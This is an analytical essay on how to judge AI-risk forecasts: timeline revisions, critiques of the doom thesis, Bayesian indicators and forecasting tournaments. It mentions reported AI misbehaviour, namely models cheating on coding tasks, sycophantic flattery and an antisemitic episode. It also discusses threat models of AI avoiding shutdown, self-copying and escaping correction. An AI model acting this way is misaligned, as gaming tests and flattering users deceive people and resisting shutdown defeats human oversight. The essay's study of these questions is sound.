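The excuse that a prediction was merely early is sometimes correct. Copernicus's followers waited almost three centuries for astronomers to detect the apparent shift in the stars that his theory implied. But people with a false theory can make the same excuse just as easily, so it should hardly change anyone's mind on its own. Tetlock therefore followed some experts in real time and compared their reactions with forecasts they had already made, as he describes in his chapter *Theory-Driven Reasoning about Plausible Pasts and Probable Futures in World Politics*.

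Forecasters can avoid the problem by stating the chance that something will happen by a particular date. In *Long range subjective probability*, Tetlock and his colleagues revisited forecasts of this kind from 1988 and 1997 about whether countries' borders or nuclear status would change. Some of the questions could not be settled until 2022. Because the experts had given probabilities for particular dates, the researchers could still score them 25 years later, and no expert could claim to have meant a later date.

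### Later dates in 2025, earlier ones in 2026

In 2025, many people who warn about AI moved their forecasts later, and critics took this as a defeat. OpenAI had released GPT-5 that August after much hype, and it disappointed many users. David Sacks, the Trump administration's AI czar, said that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, said the idea of imminent AGI was "now effectively proven wrong".

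The journalist Garrison Lovely quotes both men in Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, the opening of an article he wrote for MIT Technology Review. He interviewed 20 people who study or advocate AI safety and governance. Most said they now expected dangerous AI slightly later than they had a year before, and one, the researcher Jeffrey Ladish, thanked God for the extra time. They still thought AGI was possible and incredibly dangerous. Stuart Russell said the case for AI risk "isn't about imminence". Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, thought AGI would deserve a lot of work now even if it were only possible within the next 30 years.

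Krishnan's claim was too strong, since one disappointing model couldn't prove that AGI was far away. Russell's reply works for people who never relied on short timelines. Marcus, for example, wrote in summer 2025 that timelines of two to three years "don't even pass the sniff test", so he has no need to postpone his own call for more safety work. But anyone who argued that the world had to act at once because AGI was two years away has lost part of that argument.

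The AI Futures Project has the best-documented series of postponements. Its *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists the dates by which Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland thought there was a 50% chance of AGI.

| When they said it | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2029, then 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
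| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| Summer 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |

In January 2026, newspapers reported that the group had delayed its forecast of when AI might destroy humanity. Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* contrasted 2027, the scenario's year for AI that writes code on its own, with a new estimate in the early 2030s. The group replied that it had never been confident of 2027, and that several newspapers had compared the most likely year in its old forecast with a median in the new one. Someone can think 2027 is the most likely single year and still think AI is as likely to arrive after 2028 as before. After April 2025, Kokotajlo moved his median date for AGI about two and a half years later, and Lifland moved his about three and a half years later.

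The group accepts that it didn't display its old medians very prominently. It also put its most likely year in the scenario's title, which made the misunderstanding easy to predict.

Kokotajlo's forecast for AGI has moved both closer and further away, rather than staying a fixed distance ahead. The group infers from one of his old forecasts that his median in 2018 was around 2070, so over the next four years it came more than 40 years closer. But during 2025 he pushed it back about three and a half years, which is too much to explain by AGI not having arrived that year. He attributed the first part of that change mainly to an argument by Lifland and another forecaster about the gaps between test scores and real work. Lifland cited corrections to the group's model and the finding that AI tools had slowed programmers down. Both gave reasons to think AI was progressing more slowly than they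 had believed, and so admitted that their earlier forecasts had been too fast.

In August 2026, the group moved its dates slightly earlier again. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* puts progress at roughly 70 to 90% of the pace in *AI 2027*, up from about 65% when the group first graded the scenario. At 75% of that pace, an AI company would have AI that it valued more than its human programmers by mid-2027.

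The update also made the forecasts conditional on AI advancing as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. Earlier documents had implied that the forecasts allowed for such delays, though some of the forecasters had assumed there would be none. The new wording is clearer, but it makes a miss easier to excuse. If AI arrives later than forecast after a government has restricted it even slightly, the group can say that its assumption didn't hold. The group could prevent this excuse by estimating in advance how much a particular restriction would delay AI.

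Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, gives probabilities that are harder to make excuses for. He puts a 60% chance on this kind of AI by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. If nobody slows AI down and it still hasn't arrived by the start of 2035, something he gave a 20% chance will have happened. The weight we give his view relative to someone who had put a 60% chance on its not arriving by then should fall to a third of what it was.

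### When a later date is an honest revision

Honest forecasters sometimes have to push back their dates just because time has passed. Suppose a disaster has a 5% chance of happening each year if it hasn't happened already. The median date is then about 13 and a half years away, and it is still that far away after ten quiet years. A forecaster who had this right would always seem to be postponing the disaster. But anyone who wasn't sure the danger was real should have come to doubt it more during those ten years, because if it were real, there was only a 60% chance that all ten would be quiet.

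Evasion means moving the date without lowering one's credence in the catastrophe. Suppose someone gives a catastrophe a 20% chance and says that, if it comes, there's an 80% chance it will come within four years. When the four years pass quietly, they say the same about the next four, and then about the four after that. A listener who accepted those dates should have gone from 20% to 5% after the first period, 1% after the second, and 0.2% after the third. The warner is still at 20%. Listeners who always expected a slower schedule needn't lower their credence nearly as much, but they should stop trusting this person's dates.

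The AI Futures Project does much better than this imaginary warner. It has moved its dates in both directions, and it published its old forecasts, including the embarrassing ones, with reasons for the changes, so readers can check whether Kokotajlo moved his date honestly. But these revisions are about when AGI will arrive, and the group's list doesn't show how its members' estimates of the danger changed over the same years. A later arrival should lower those estimates a little, and readers can't tell from the list whether Kokotajlo became less worried when he moved his date.

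It's easiest to judge a forecast fairly before its deadline passes. *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, from the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, expects Anthropic's forecast to be "clearly falsified by the middle of 2027". It makes a milder forecast, that by early 2027 AI might make research engineering at the leading companies about twice as fast. It also asks what probability Anthropic attaches to its prediction, since some of the company's statements sound like more than 50% and others are harder to interpret. If AGI hasn't arrived by the deadline, that should count more against a forecaster who meant 80% than against one who meant 20%, because the second thought a miss was likely.

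## How can a prediction be weighed if it cannot be tested before the event?

Anthropic's forecast had a date, so Redwood Research could say in advance when it would fail. The core claim has no date, and nobody can test it directly until someone builds AI more capable than people. Some critics consider this a worse fault than any number of failed predictions.

Barnett and colleagues, who run the AI company Mechanize, made the charge most fully in November 2025, in a response to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In that book, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares defend the core claim as near-certain. They argue that AI trained by present methods will end up with preferences very unlike ours and, once it is powerful enough, will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them. Because the claim is about present training methods, Barnett and colleagues expected evidence from present systems. They found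 mostly parables, and one of the book's three parts is a story about an imaginary AI.

Barnett and colleagues want Yudkowsky and Soares's theory to imply something testable about weaker systems, and don't demand to see a superintelligence that has already turned on people. They think the theory would most naturally predict that AI will plot to kill everyone in situations its training never covered. Millions of people use AI in such situations every day and rarely if ever catch it doing so. Barnett and colleagues also say that Yudkowsky and Soares didn't foresee language models, or how easy it would be to make them friendly, yet treat each new fact as compatible with what they had always said. They call the theory "functionally unfalsifiable" and closer to theology than to science.

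### Three complaints in one

If companies use present methods to build AI far more capable than people, and people are still safely in charge decades later, everyone will be able to see that the book's core claim is false. The claim is therefore not unfalsifiable in the sense that no observation could ever count against it.

Calling a prediction untestable can also mean that the test comes too late. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that this is true of their prediction and think it is the central difficulty. They argue that engineers can try out ideas and survive their mistakes while AI is too weak to overpower people, but once it is strong enough, the ideas have to work the first time. Barnett and colleagues reply that there is no sharp line between the two periods. Microsoft is hard to shut down but can't take over the world, and they expect AI to pass through a similar middle stage in which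 people can notice problems and fix them. If so, people can test the core claim during that stage. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, the lack of a safe test is a fact about AI rather than something they invented to protect their theory.

The most damaging complaint is that the theory predicts nothing that its rivals don't. If two views give the same probability to everything people will see before the event, every observation has a likelihood ratio of 1 and favors neither. Anyone 99% confident in the theory would then have to have started there or got there by argument alone.

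Yudkowsky has answered that an endpoint can be easier to predict than the path to it. Nobody can say when a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute will decay, but after an hour it almost certainly will have. That is true, but people who know an endpoint usually know it from a theory that also implies something about the path. A physicist who knows the half-life can predict that about half of a large sample will have decayed after the first minute, and an astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the earth can say where it will appear in the sky beforehand.

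People can sometimes infer that a technology is possible long before they know what it will look like, as they did with flying machines by watching birds. But that inference showed only that such machines were possible, and similar reasoning about AI supports the claim that the risk is serious much better than the claim that disaster is nearly certain.

### How much friendly chatbots show

Yudkowsky and Soares answer the point about everyday use in a passage that Barnett and colleagues quote. Companies trained chatbots repeatedly until they said they were friendly, so hearing them say it is "just not very much evidence" about what is going on inside. Many different goals could lead an AI to act nicely in ordinary situations, and the book argues that most of them would be disastrous if a powerful AI pursued them hard.

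Barnett and colleagues object that one could say this about anybody. A coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone, but without specific evidence the idea is implausible. But their comparison leaves out the training. If the employer had rejected every previous candidate who didn't bring cookies, the cookies would be weak evidence of this coworker's generosity. We would still trust the coworker because we know from long experience that hardly anyone poisons an office, but nobody has such experience with AI more powerful than people.

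Suppose, as a rough estimate, that today's chatbots had a 95% chance of being mostly friendly if the core claim is true and a 99% chance if it is false. Seeing that they are mostly friendly then lowers a 20% credence in the claim to about 19%. This is weak evidence, as Yudkowsky and Soares maintain, but not zero evidence.

They also cite AI's bad behaviour in support of their theory, including models that cheated on coding tasks, a ChatGPT update that made it flatter its users, and Grok's "MechaHitler" episode. They can consistently count these cases while discounting friendliness only if an absence of such cases would have counted against the theory. Suppose strange behaviour that nobody wanted had a 60% chance of appearing if the core claim is true and a 30% chance if it is false. Seeing it raises a 20% credence in the claim to 33%, and not seeing it would have lowered that credence to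 12.5%.

Barnett and colleagues think the examples count against the theory, because flattery, cheating and antisemitism are human failings and the theory is about alien ones. S.K., a forum user who answered their essay point by point, offers a stranger example, an obsession with spirals in OpenAI's GPT-4o and some of Anthropic's models. But the theory's core claim is about goals that an AI's makers didn't intend, whether or not a human might have them. S.K. points out that the flattery broke OpenAI's published rules, so it was unintended. That gives some support to the premise that AI will tend to have unintended goals, but much less to the premise that AI could escape correction, because people noticed the problem. Barnett and colleagues add that companies have made their models far more obedient by fixing such faults one version at a time.

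S.K. argues that nobody has caught an AI plotting to kill everyone because no existing system could survive without people or take over from them, so it would gain nothing by trying. That is reasonable, but it also means that good behaviour can't reassure anyone until AI is strong enough to benefit from behaving badly. S.K.'s example of engineers overlooking a dangerous goal comes from the *AI 2027* scenario, so it illustrates how this could happen but isn't evidence that it will.

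### Untestable from both sides

Some people who warn about AI argue that whether a prediction is testable depends on which other prediction you compare it with. If a dog is in a burning room, Anna might say the fire will grow and kill the dog, while Ben says the fire will soon go out. They disagree about the next few minutes, so they can easily find out who is right. Carla says the fire will grow but the dog will somehow be fine. Anna and Carla expect the same things until the end, so neither can complain that only the other's view is untestable.

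According to this argument, people who warn about AI made many testable predictions that distinguish them from those who expected AI to stall or remain a simple tool, but far fewer that distinguish them from people like Barnett, who expect very capable AI and a good outcome.

Critics answer that if a prophet announces that a god will destroy the world, people should ask for a miracle before they give away their possessions. They argue that it would be an odd coincidence if someone knew about the catastrophe but nothing that comes before it.

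The argument from the burning room is correct that nothing Anna and Carla see before the end favours either view. But one view may still be more probable, because there were much better reasons for it from the start. So critics can fairly ask for those reasons, especially from someone who is nearly certain.

They should ask the same of extreme optimists. The investor Marc Andreessen puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 0%, according to Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong*, an essay against such estimates. Under Bayes' rule, odds of zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio are still zero, so no observation could change the mind of someone who really believed this. The same is true of someone who puts the chance at exactly 100%.

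### What credence an untested claim deserves

An untestable claim can still be true. If the claim that AI will destroy humanity can't be tested, the opposite claim can't be tested either. The probabilities of the two claims must add up to 100%, so a lack of tests can't lower both.

Until a claim is tested, confidence in it should rest on its arguments and a sensible base rate. Arguments can justify treating AI as a serious risk much more easily than they can justify near-certainty. In physics or engineering, people become nearly certain of a claim after it has passed many tests it could have failed.

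People should defer less to someone who could name an observation that would change their mind but won't. Believers in conspiracy theories, for example, often adjust their claims so that nothing could refute them. But some people can't name a test because no good one exists for their subject, and they have done nothing wrong if they keep their confidence modest.

### Should governments use these probabilities?

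In 2024 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that governments shouldn't base policy on anyone's estimate of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. Such an estimate could come from a record of similar events, a well-tested theory of how the event would happen, or someone's judgement. In their view, no such record or theory exists, and judgement alone isn't reliable enough.

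The Cosmos Institute essay makes a related argument by comparing p(doom) estimates with the work of John Graunt, a London merchant who used parish records in 1662 to estimate that 36 in every 100 children died before their sixth birthday. If he had doubled the figure, the same records would have shown that he was wrong. Nothing corrects a p(doom) in this way, and people's estimates range from 0% to 99%. If cardiologists looking at the same scans disagreed that much about a patient, we would doubt some of the cardiologists. An estimate of 30% also seems impossible to prove wrong, because a good outcome is consistent with the remaining 70%.

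One outcome can't refute a 30% estimate, but it can favour one forecaster over another. If companies build superintelligence and people survive, that outcome favours someone who gave survival a 50% chance over someone who gave it 5% by ten to one. The essay is therefore wrong that no outcome could help to settle such a disagreement, although people could learn from the outcome only if they survived.

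A government also doesn't usually need an exact figure, since a cheap safety test may be worth having whether the risk is 1% or 25%. The essay points out that governments prepare for pandemics without agreeing on a probability, by funding several approaches and preferring cheap, reversible steps. This is sensible, but anyone dividing money between AI and pandemics is still making a rough judgement about probabilities, and stating that judgement openly at least lets others criticise it.

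The essay makes a stronger case against false precision. Some people multiply a guessed probability of extinction by the enormous harm it would cause and treat the result as a measurement. Even a tiny guess, which nobody can check, then makes preventing extinction outweigh every other cause.

### Evidence that arrives earlier

The Cosmos Institute essay recommends testing narrower claims instead, such as that AI above some level of ability will resist correction, or that it will behave differently once it has passed its safety tests. Such a finding can serve as an indicator, an observation made before the event that is more likely if the core claim is true than if it is false.

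Suppose an indicator has a 60% probability if the core claim is true and 40% if it is false. For a reader who starts at 20%, Bayes' rule gives:

credence if the indicator appears = (0.2 × 0.6) ÷ (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.4) = 27%

credence if it doesn't appear = (0.2 × 0.4) ÷ (0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 14%

One indicator of this kind changes the reader's estimate only a little, but several can change it a lot. If the indicators were independent, eight in a row failing to appear would lower the estimate below 1%, and fifteen in a row appearing would raise it to 99%. Real indicators overlap, so it would take more of them.

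Nobody can check the 60% and the 40%, which are judgements too, because no tested theory connects an AI's behaviour in a laboratory with the end of humanity. But people can write them down before they know the result. Someone who gives the indicator the same probability either way has admitted that it is irrelevant to them, and can't cite it afterwards as support. Writing down both numbers beforehand is the best answer to the complaint that Yudkowsky and Soares declare every new fact compatible with their theory. A fact can be compatible with a theory without supporting it, and a forecaster who has written down both numbers has to accept whatever change in belief they imply.

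### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried people

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried to find indicators that people on both sides would accept. It used an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to identify the evidence that would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that the project recruited 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-range forecasts in tournaments. The concerned group were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well.

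All the participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse from which humanity doesn't recover. For eight weeks they argued on a private forum and met in pairs on video calls, where they had to summarise each other's views. They and the organisers came up with about 250 possible indicators, most of which people could check by 2030. The organisers turned the most promising ones into precise questions. Participants then estimated how likely each event was, and how likely they would consider the catastrophe if that event happened.

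By the end, the sceptics' median estimate of the chance of the catastrophe had risen from 0.1% to 0.12%, and the concerned participants' median had fallen from 25% to 20%. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI more seriously, rather than because of the sceptics' arguments.

The table gives the groups' median answers for some of the questions. Each figure is a separate median, so the numbers in a row may not be exactly consistent with each other.

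| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of the event | Concerned: catastrophe if it happens / if not | Sceptics: chance of the event | Sceptics: catastrophe if it happens / if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 25% / 23% | 1% | 1% / 0.1% |
| Respected alignment researchers change their minds about the risk | 20% | 6% / 32% | 3% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
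| Major powers declare war on each other | 11.5% | 40% / 19% | 2% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
| Superforecasters change their minds about the risk | 30% | 28% / 17% | 5% | 1% / 0.02% |
| Experts expect technologies that could cause extinction | 40% | 25% / 25% | 20% | 0.75% / 0.19% |
| The US economy grows by more than 4% a year on average | 25% | 25% / 25% | 10% | 0.1% / 0.1% |

The METR question was among the best at narrowing the gap between the groups, but on average its answer would close only about 5% of it (1.2 of 22.7 percentage points). Data on economic growth would not change the median person's forecast in either group, although critics like Hanania ask where the growth is. Each group would learn a lot from hearing that people it already trusted had changed their minds. That is reasonable if those people would change their minds only for good reasons, but it leaves open what those reasons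 would be.

The average is small partly because the sceptics started with low estimates. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't, without inconsistency, expect more than a 10% chance of ever raising that estimate to 1%. The average also doesn't show how strongly they would react to a surprise. A positive finding by METR would multiply the median sceptic's estimate by about ten, and one sceptic said that the group regarded even a 1% risk as high. The break-ins of 2026 are related to this question but don't answer it, because an AI that can hack into a company can't necessarily keep itself running when people try to shut it down.

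Rosenberg and colleagues doubt that the groups simply misunderstood each other, since each could describe the other's main arguments well. But one reader of the institute's summary noticed that the sceptics had left out the concerned group's view that survival would require many things to go right. The sceptics themselves thought extinction would require many things to go wrong.

They also disagreed about timing. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. The sceptics put the chance of at least one of several very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years at 30%, and the concerned group put it at 40%. Some of these outcomes fell short of extinction, such as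 the loss of half the population. Indicators for 2030 can hardly resolve a disagreement about what will happen centuries later.

The study was small, and the organisers chose participants because they disagreed. The organisers also asked about one event at a time, so nobody knows how much the groups would change their views if several surprising events happened together.

### Conditional trees

The institute had also been developing a method for finding better questions. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts, most of them worried about AI, and three superforecasters. Each interviewee first gave a probability that AI would reduce the human population below 5,000 by 2100. They then described an event, often in 2030, that would noticeably change this probability, followed by a later event that would change it again, and so on. The result is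 a tree in which each branch shows how the probability changes if an event happens.

The team turned the answers into 75 precise questions and asked eight superforecasters to rate them. Its measure was the share of a person's uncertainty that the answer to a question would remove on average. For a credence *p*, the usual formula is:

uncertainty = −*p* × log *p* − (1 − *p*) × log(1 − *p*)

This measure of uncertainty is highest at 50% and falls to zero at 0% and 100%. The 60%-and-40% indicator would remove about 2.6% of the uncertainty of a reader who starts at 20%. That is close to the figure for the concerned group's best questions in the adversarial collaboration, so the worked example is about as informative as the real indicators people have found.

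McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of their questions with ten of the most popular AI questions on public forecasting sites. Nine of theirs were more informative than any of the popular ones. Among questions that people could settle by 2030, theirs were on average nine times as informative. The best popular question removed only 0.28% of the uncertainty about extinction. Forecasters spend a lot of effort on questions such as whether a computer will pass a particular Turing test, but success or failure on these is very weak evidence about extinction.

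The highest-rated question from the interviews removed 6.3%, but it was about whether AI would cause large numbers of deaths and whether people would respond badly. Another top question was whether, by 2030, AI systems would do something like freeze the assets of at least 1% of a country's population for over a year. The superforecasters would learn most from events that are already disasters, so the complaint that the test comes too late applies here too. The experts put more weight on whether researchers manage to align AI, which people might find out earlier and with less harm.

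The results are tentative because there were only eight raters and some forecasts took a minute or less. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), a public series of forecasting questions, lets anyone estimate the chance of extinction with and without four of the indicators. This gives participants a record of what they thought each indicator meant before they knew whether it would appear.

### Betting on the end of the world

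Bookmakers lose money when their odds are wrong, but the Cosmos Institute essay observes that no market penalises a bad p(doom). An ordinary bet on extinction can't work because nobody could collect the winnings if it happened. The usual solution is for the sceptic to pay first. For example, a sceptic gives a worried person $100 now and gets $200 back in four years if humanity still exists.

This bet is in effect a loan at about 19% a year. If a bank would lend the same $100 at 5%, the worried person would owe about $122 after four years, and neither loan would be repaid if humanity died out first. Even someone certain of doom would therefore do better to borrow from the bank, so refusing the sceptic's offer isn't a sign of insincerity. The sceptic's willingness to lend is not much more informative, because the loan earns a good return if humanity survives, and any other investment would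 also be worthless if it doesn't.

Such a deal can show how much someone prefers money now to money later. A person who really expects to die within four years has little reason to save, so it is fair to ask why they are paying into a pension. But people also save out of habit or for their families, and many who treat AI as a serious risk still think they will probably grow old.

Bets on indicators work much better because both sides will be alive to settle them. The concerned group gave the METR finding a 25% chance and the sceptics gave it 1%. A concerned participant could pay a sceptic $10 for a promise of $100 if METR reports such a finding by 2030. The buyer would expect to receive $25 on average, and the seller would expect to pay out $1. Both would think they had a good deal, and the winner would have shown better judgement about what AI can do by 2030. But the two sides can bet only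 where they disagree. On a question about AI's coding ability, the concerned group said 65% and the sceptics said 70%, which left them almost nothing to bet on, even though the concerned group thought a catastrophe was more than a hundred times as likely as the sceptics did.

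## Does accuracy about the near future show who is right about long-run risk?

A bet on what AI can do by 2030 helps test the core claim only if people who forecast the near future well are also better judges of distant dangers. Much of the track-record argument assumes this, because critics cite predictions that failed within a few years as a reason to distrust warnings about the rest of the century. The most direct evidence comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, shortly before ChatGPT came out.

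### Two groups who couldn't persuade each other

The organisers recruited 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on dangers such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. Participants made their own forecasts, refined them in teams and argued with the other group. Nobody could wait until 2100 to pay out prizes, so for long-range questions the organisers rewarded people who correctly predicted what the other participants would say. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these medians:

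| Event | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI reduces the population below 5,000 by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |
| AI reduces the population below 5,000 by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the experts' median probability of extinction by 2100 was about eight times the superforecasters'. Four months of discussion didn't materially change either group's views.

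Even if humanity survives to 2100, that will be only weak evidence about which group was right. The experts put the probability of survival at 97% and the superforecasters at 99.6%, a likelihood ratio of about 0.97. Humanity would have to survive about 26 separate dangers with the same two forecasts before the evidence favoured the superforecasters by two to one. The institute therefore also asked about the next few years, partly to find out whether accuracy on those questions was linked to people's views on long-run risk.

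Neither group was a neutral sample. Readers discussing Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* pointed out that 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended an effective altruism meetup, and that 51% of the experts and 19% of the superforecasters had dropped out. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* reports that Peter McCluskey, one of the more worried superforecasters, noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, though he came across only a small fraction of the participants.

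The estimates may also depend on how the organisers asked for them. In a survey of the public, asking for odds instead of percentages lowered estimates of the chance of extinction by a factor of about a million. An employee of the institute thought the format probably affected the tournament's participants less, but added that there was very little research on forecasts of such low probabilities.

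### What had happened by 2025

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports how much probability each group had given to what AI went on to achieve on four tests:

| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
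| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (comprehension of long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters more than the experts. The experts' figure for the olympiad is close to the 8% that Paul Christiano gave in his bet with Yudkowsky.

On climate technology, both groups made the opposite mistake, and the experts' was larger. The median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected $4.50. It cost $7.50. Experts also expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million.

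The climate experts and the AI experts were mostly different people, but specialists may tend to expect their own field to move fast. That tendency would make forecasts more accurate in a field that did move fast and less accurate in one that didn't. The AI experts' advantage may therefore come partly from a general optimism about technology and partly from their knowledge of AI.

Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts were almost equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores are spread), small enough to be due to chance. Both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public. But individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but it still showed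 no sign of beating the trend rule.

The simple rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about things that change slowly. This limits what a good score can show about a person's judgement of catastrophes. Someone who always predicts no change will be right every year until a disaster happens, whether or not a danger is building up.

### Why accuracy and worry were unrelated

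The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy with their estimates of long-run risks. Every correlation was close to zero and none was statistically significant, so participants' accuracy did not predict how worried they were.

In this tournament, the more accurate participants were no less worried than the rest, so a good short-range record is a poor reason to prefer either a low or a high estimate of long-run risk. This weakens a common reason for siding with the superforecasters. Scott Alexander put the chance of extinction by AI at 33% before he read the tournament's results in 2023, and lowered it to 20–25% afterwards, partly out of respect for forecasters with such good records. He still has some reason to take their disagreement seriously, because they thought about the question for months.

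The result doesn't prove that forecasting skill is irrelevant to judging long-run risk. With so few questions, luck has a large effect on each person's score. Suppose a quarter of the variation in scores came from lasting differences in skill, and the true correlation between skill and worry was 0.3. The expected correlation between scores and worry would then be 0.15 (0.3 × √0.25), which is barely distinguishable from zero in a sample of 169 people.

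The scores also combined several subjects, so a participant who forecast AI very well but did poorly on nuclear weapons and hydrogen would have had a middling score. The overall correlation therefore can't show whether people who forecast AI well are more worried about AI.

Most participants in the tournament were also fairly skilled. Height may not predict who scores most among professional basketball players, because nearly all of them are tall, but being tall still helps. Likewise, the tournament shows little about how far to trust someone whose forecasts are much worse than the participants'. Critics can still argue that Yudkowsky's early failures put him in that category, but they would have to show this from his record.

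Even a much larger set of questions might not have helped. The tournament's report found surprisingly high agreement between the participants most and least concerned about AI on 45 shorter-run indicators. Two people who make the same forecasts get the same score, whichever of them is right about the danger.

Karger and colleagues found that strong proponents of AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future. These proponents also overestimated how worried other participants would be. Karger and colleagues think this fits people who look for evidence that confirms their views when embarrassing feedback is far off. That may be true, but we should also expect ordinary near-term forecasts from anyone who thinks the danger comes only from AI more capable than people. Sceptics who make confident forecasts about 2100 are just as far from embarrassing feedback.

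The participants who best predicted other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of risk. Among the top fifth of superforecasters on this measure, the median estimate for extinction by AI was 0.088%. Among the top fifth of experts, a group of only five people, it was 0.24%. Hadshar notes that superforecasters did better because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a small group who often discuss forecasts with each other. The measure may therefore reflect how well participants knew one another's views more than how well they understood AI.

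There is some contrary evidence. One reader of the announcement noticed that several forecasters who had done especially well in Alexander's own contests, including the group Samotsvety and the site Metaculus, gave higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster. The reader admitted that the sample was tiny and that membership of the same community might explain the pattern.

### Do the benchmark results vindicate the worried?

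The superforecasters were less worried about AI and also underestimated its progress more. It is tempting to conclude that they underestimated the danger too.

Christiano's rule for weighing forecasters gives a rough idea of how much these results should matter. For a reader who first gave the two groups equal weight, the olympiad result leaves the experts with 3.7 times the superforecasters' weight (8.6 ÷ 2.3). Multiplying the ratios for all four tests would give about 65, but the four results mostly reflect one mistake about how quickly AI would improve, so 3.7 is closer to a fair figure. With that ratio, the reader's estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 would rise from 1.7% to 2.4%. Giving the experts all the weight would raise it only to 3%. That supports treating AI as a serious risk, but even the experts' estimate is far too low to support the claim that catastrophe is likely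 or near-certain.

Even this small increase assumes that skill at forecasting test scores carries over to judging danger. A survey after the tournament gives a reason to doubt that it carries over far. The organisers asked participants to assume that AGI would arrive by 2070 and then estimate the chance of extinction by 2100. The table compares the answers with what the same respondents had said without that assumption:

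| Group | Extinction by AI by 2100 | Extinction by 2100 if AGI arrives by 2070 |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.225% | 1% |
| AI experts | 2% | 6% |

Even if superforecasters were certain that AGI was coming, they would be only half as worried as the experts were without that certainty. Most of the disagreement was about what would happen once AGI existed. Participants who doubted the danger argued that killing everyone would be extremely difficult, that people would defend themselves, and that nobody would give AI control of critical systems. An AI's high score on a mathematics test is little evidence against any of these objections.

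But superforecasters can't treat the benchmark results as irrelevant either. Their own answers imply that anyone who now thinks AGI by 2070 is much more likely should have moved their risk estimate some way towards 1%. According to Astral Codex Ten, when the institute went back to a few participants in May 2023, after the release of GPT-4, most kept their old estimates.

The superforecasters also didn't dismiss the problem, despite their low estimates. When the organisers asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent existential disasters, both groups gave AI the largest share.

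### Better AI and a changed world

Hanania distinguishes between predicting that AI will improve fast and predicting that it will transform the world, which helps to explain how much a good record on one kind of prediction should count toward another. The core claim about AI risk is separate from both, because AI could transform the economy while people stay in control of it, or become dangerous before it has much effect on growth.

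Someone who foresaw the benchmark results deserves more trust on whether people will build very capable AI, which is the first premise of the case for AI risk. Predicting economic change also requires judging how quickly companies will adopt AI, what the law will allow and how people will react. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* argues that AI's technical progress is easier to predict than its social effects. For example, AI companions and the harm done by flattering chatbots surprised most observers, while the widely predicted use of AI to manipulate elections has not materialised.

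The absence of the growth and job losses that Hanania asks about therefore counts mainly against people who predicted fast economic change. It also counts slightly against one version of the core claim, in which people come to rely on AI too heavily to switch it off, because slow adoption gives them more time to notice the problem. It is very weak evidence about whether training gives an AI goals that its makers didn't intend.

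A more relevant record for that premise would consist of predictions about how new models behave on unfamiliar tasks and whether engineers manage to correct what goes wrong. The institute's list of subjects for the resolved questions covers AI's abilities but not its goals.

### What the answers due in 2030 could add

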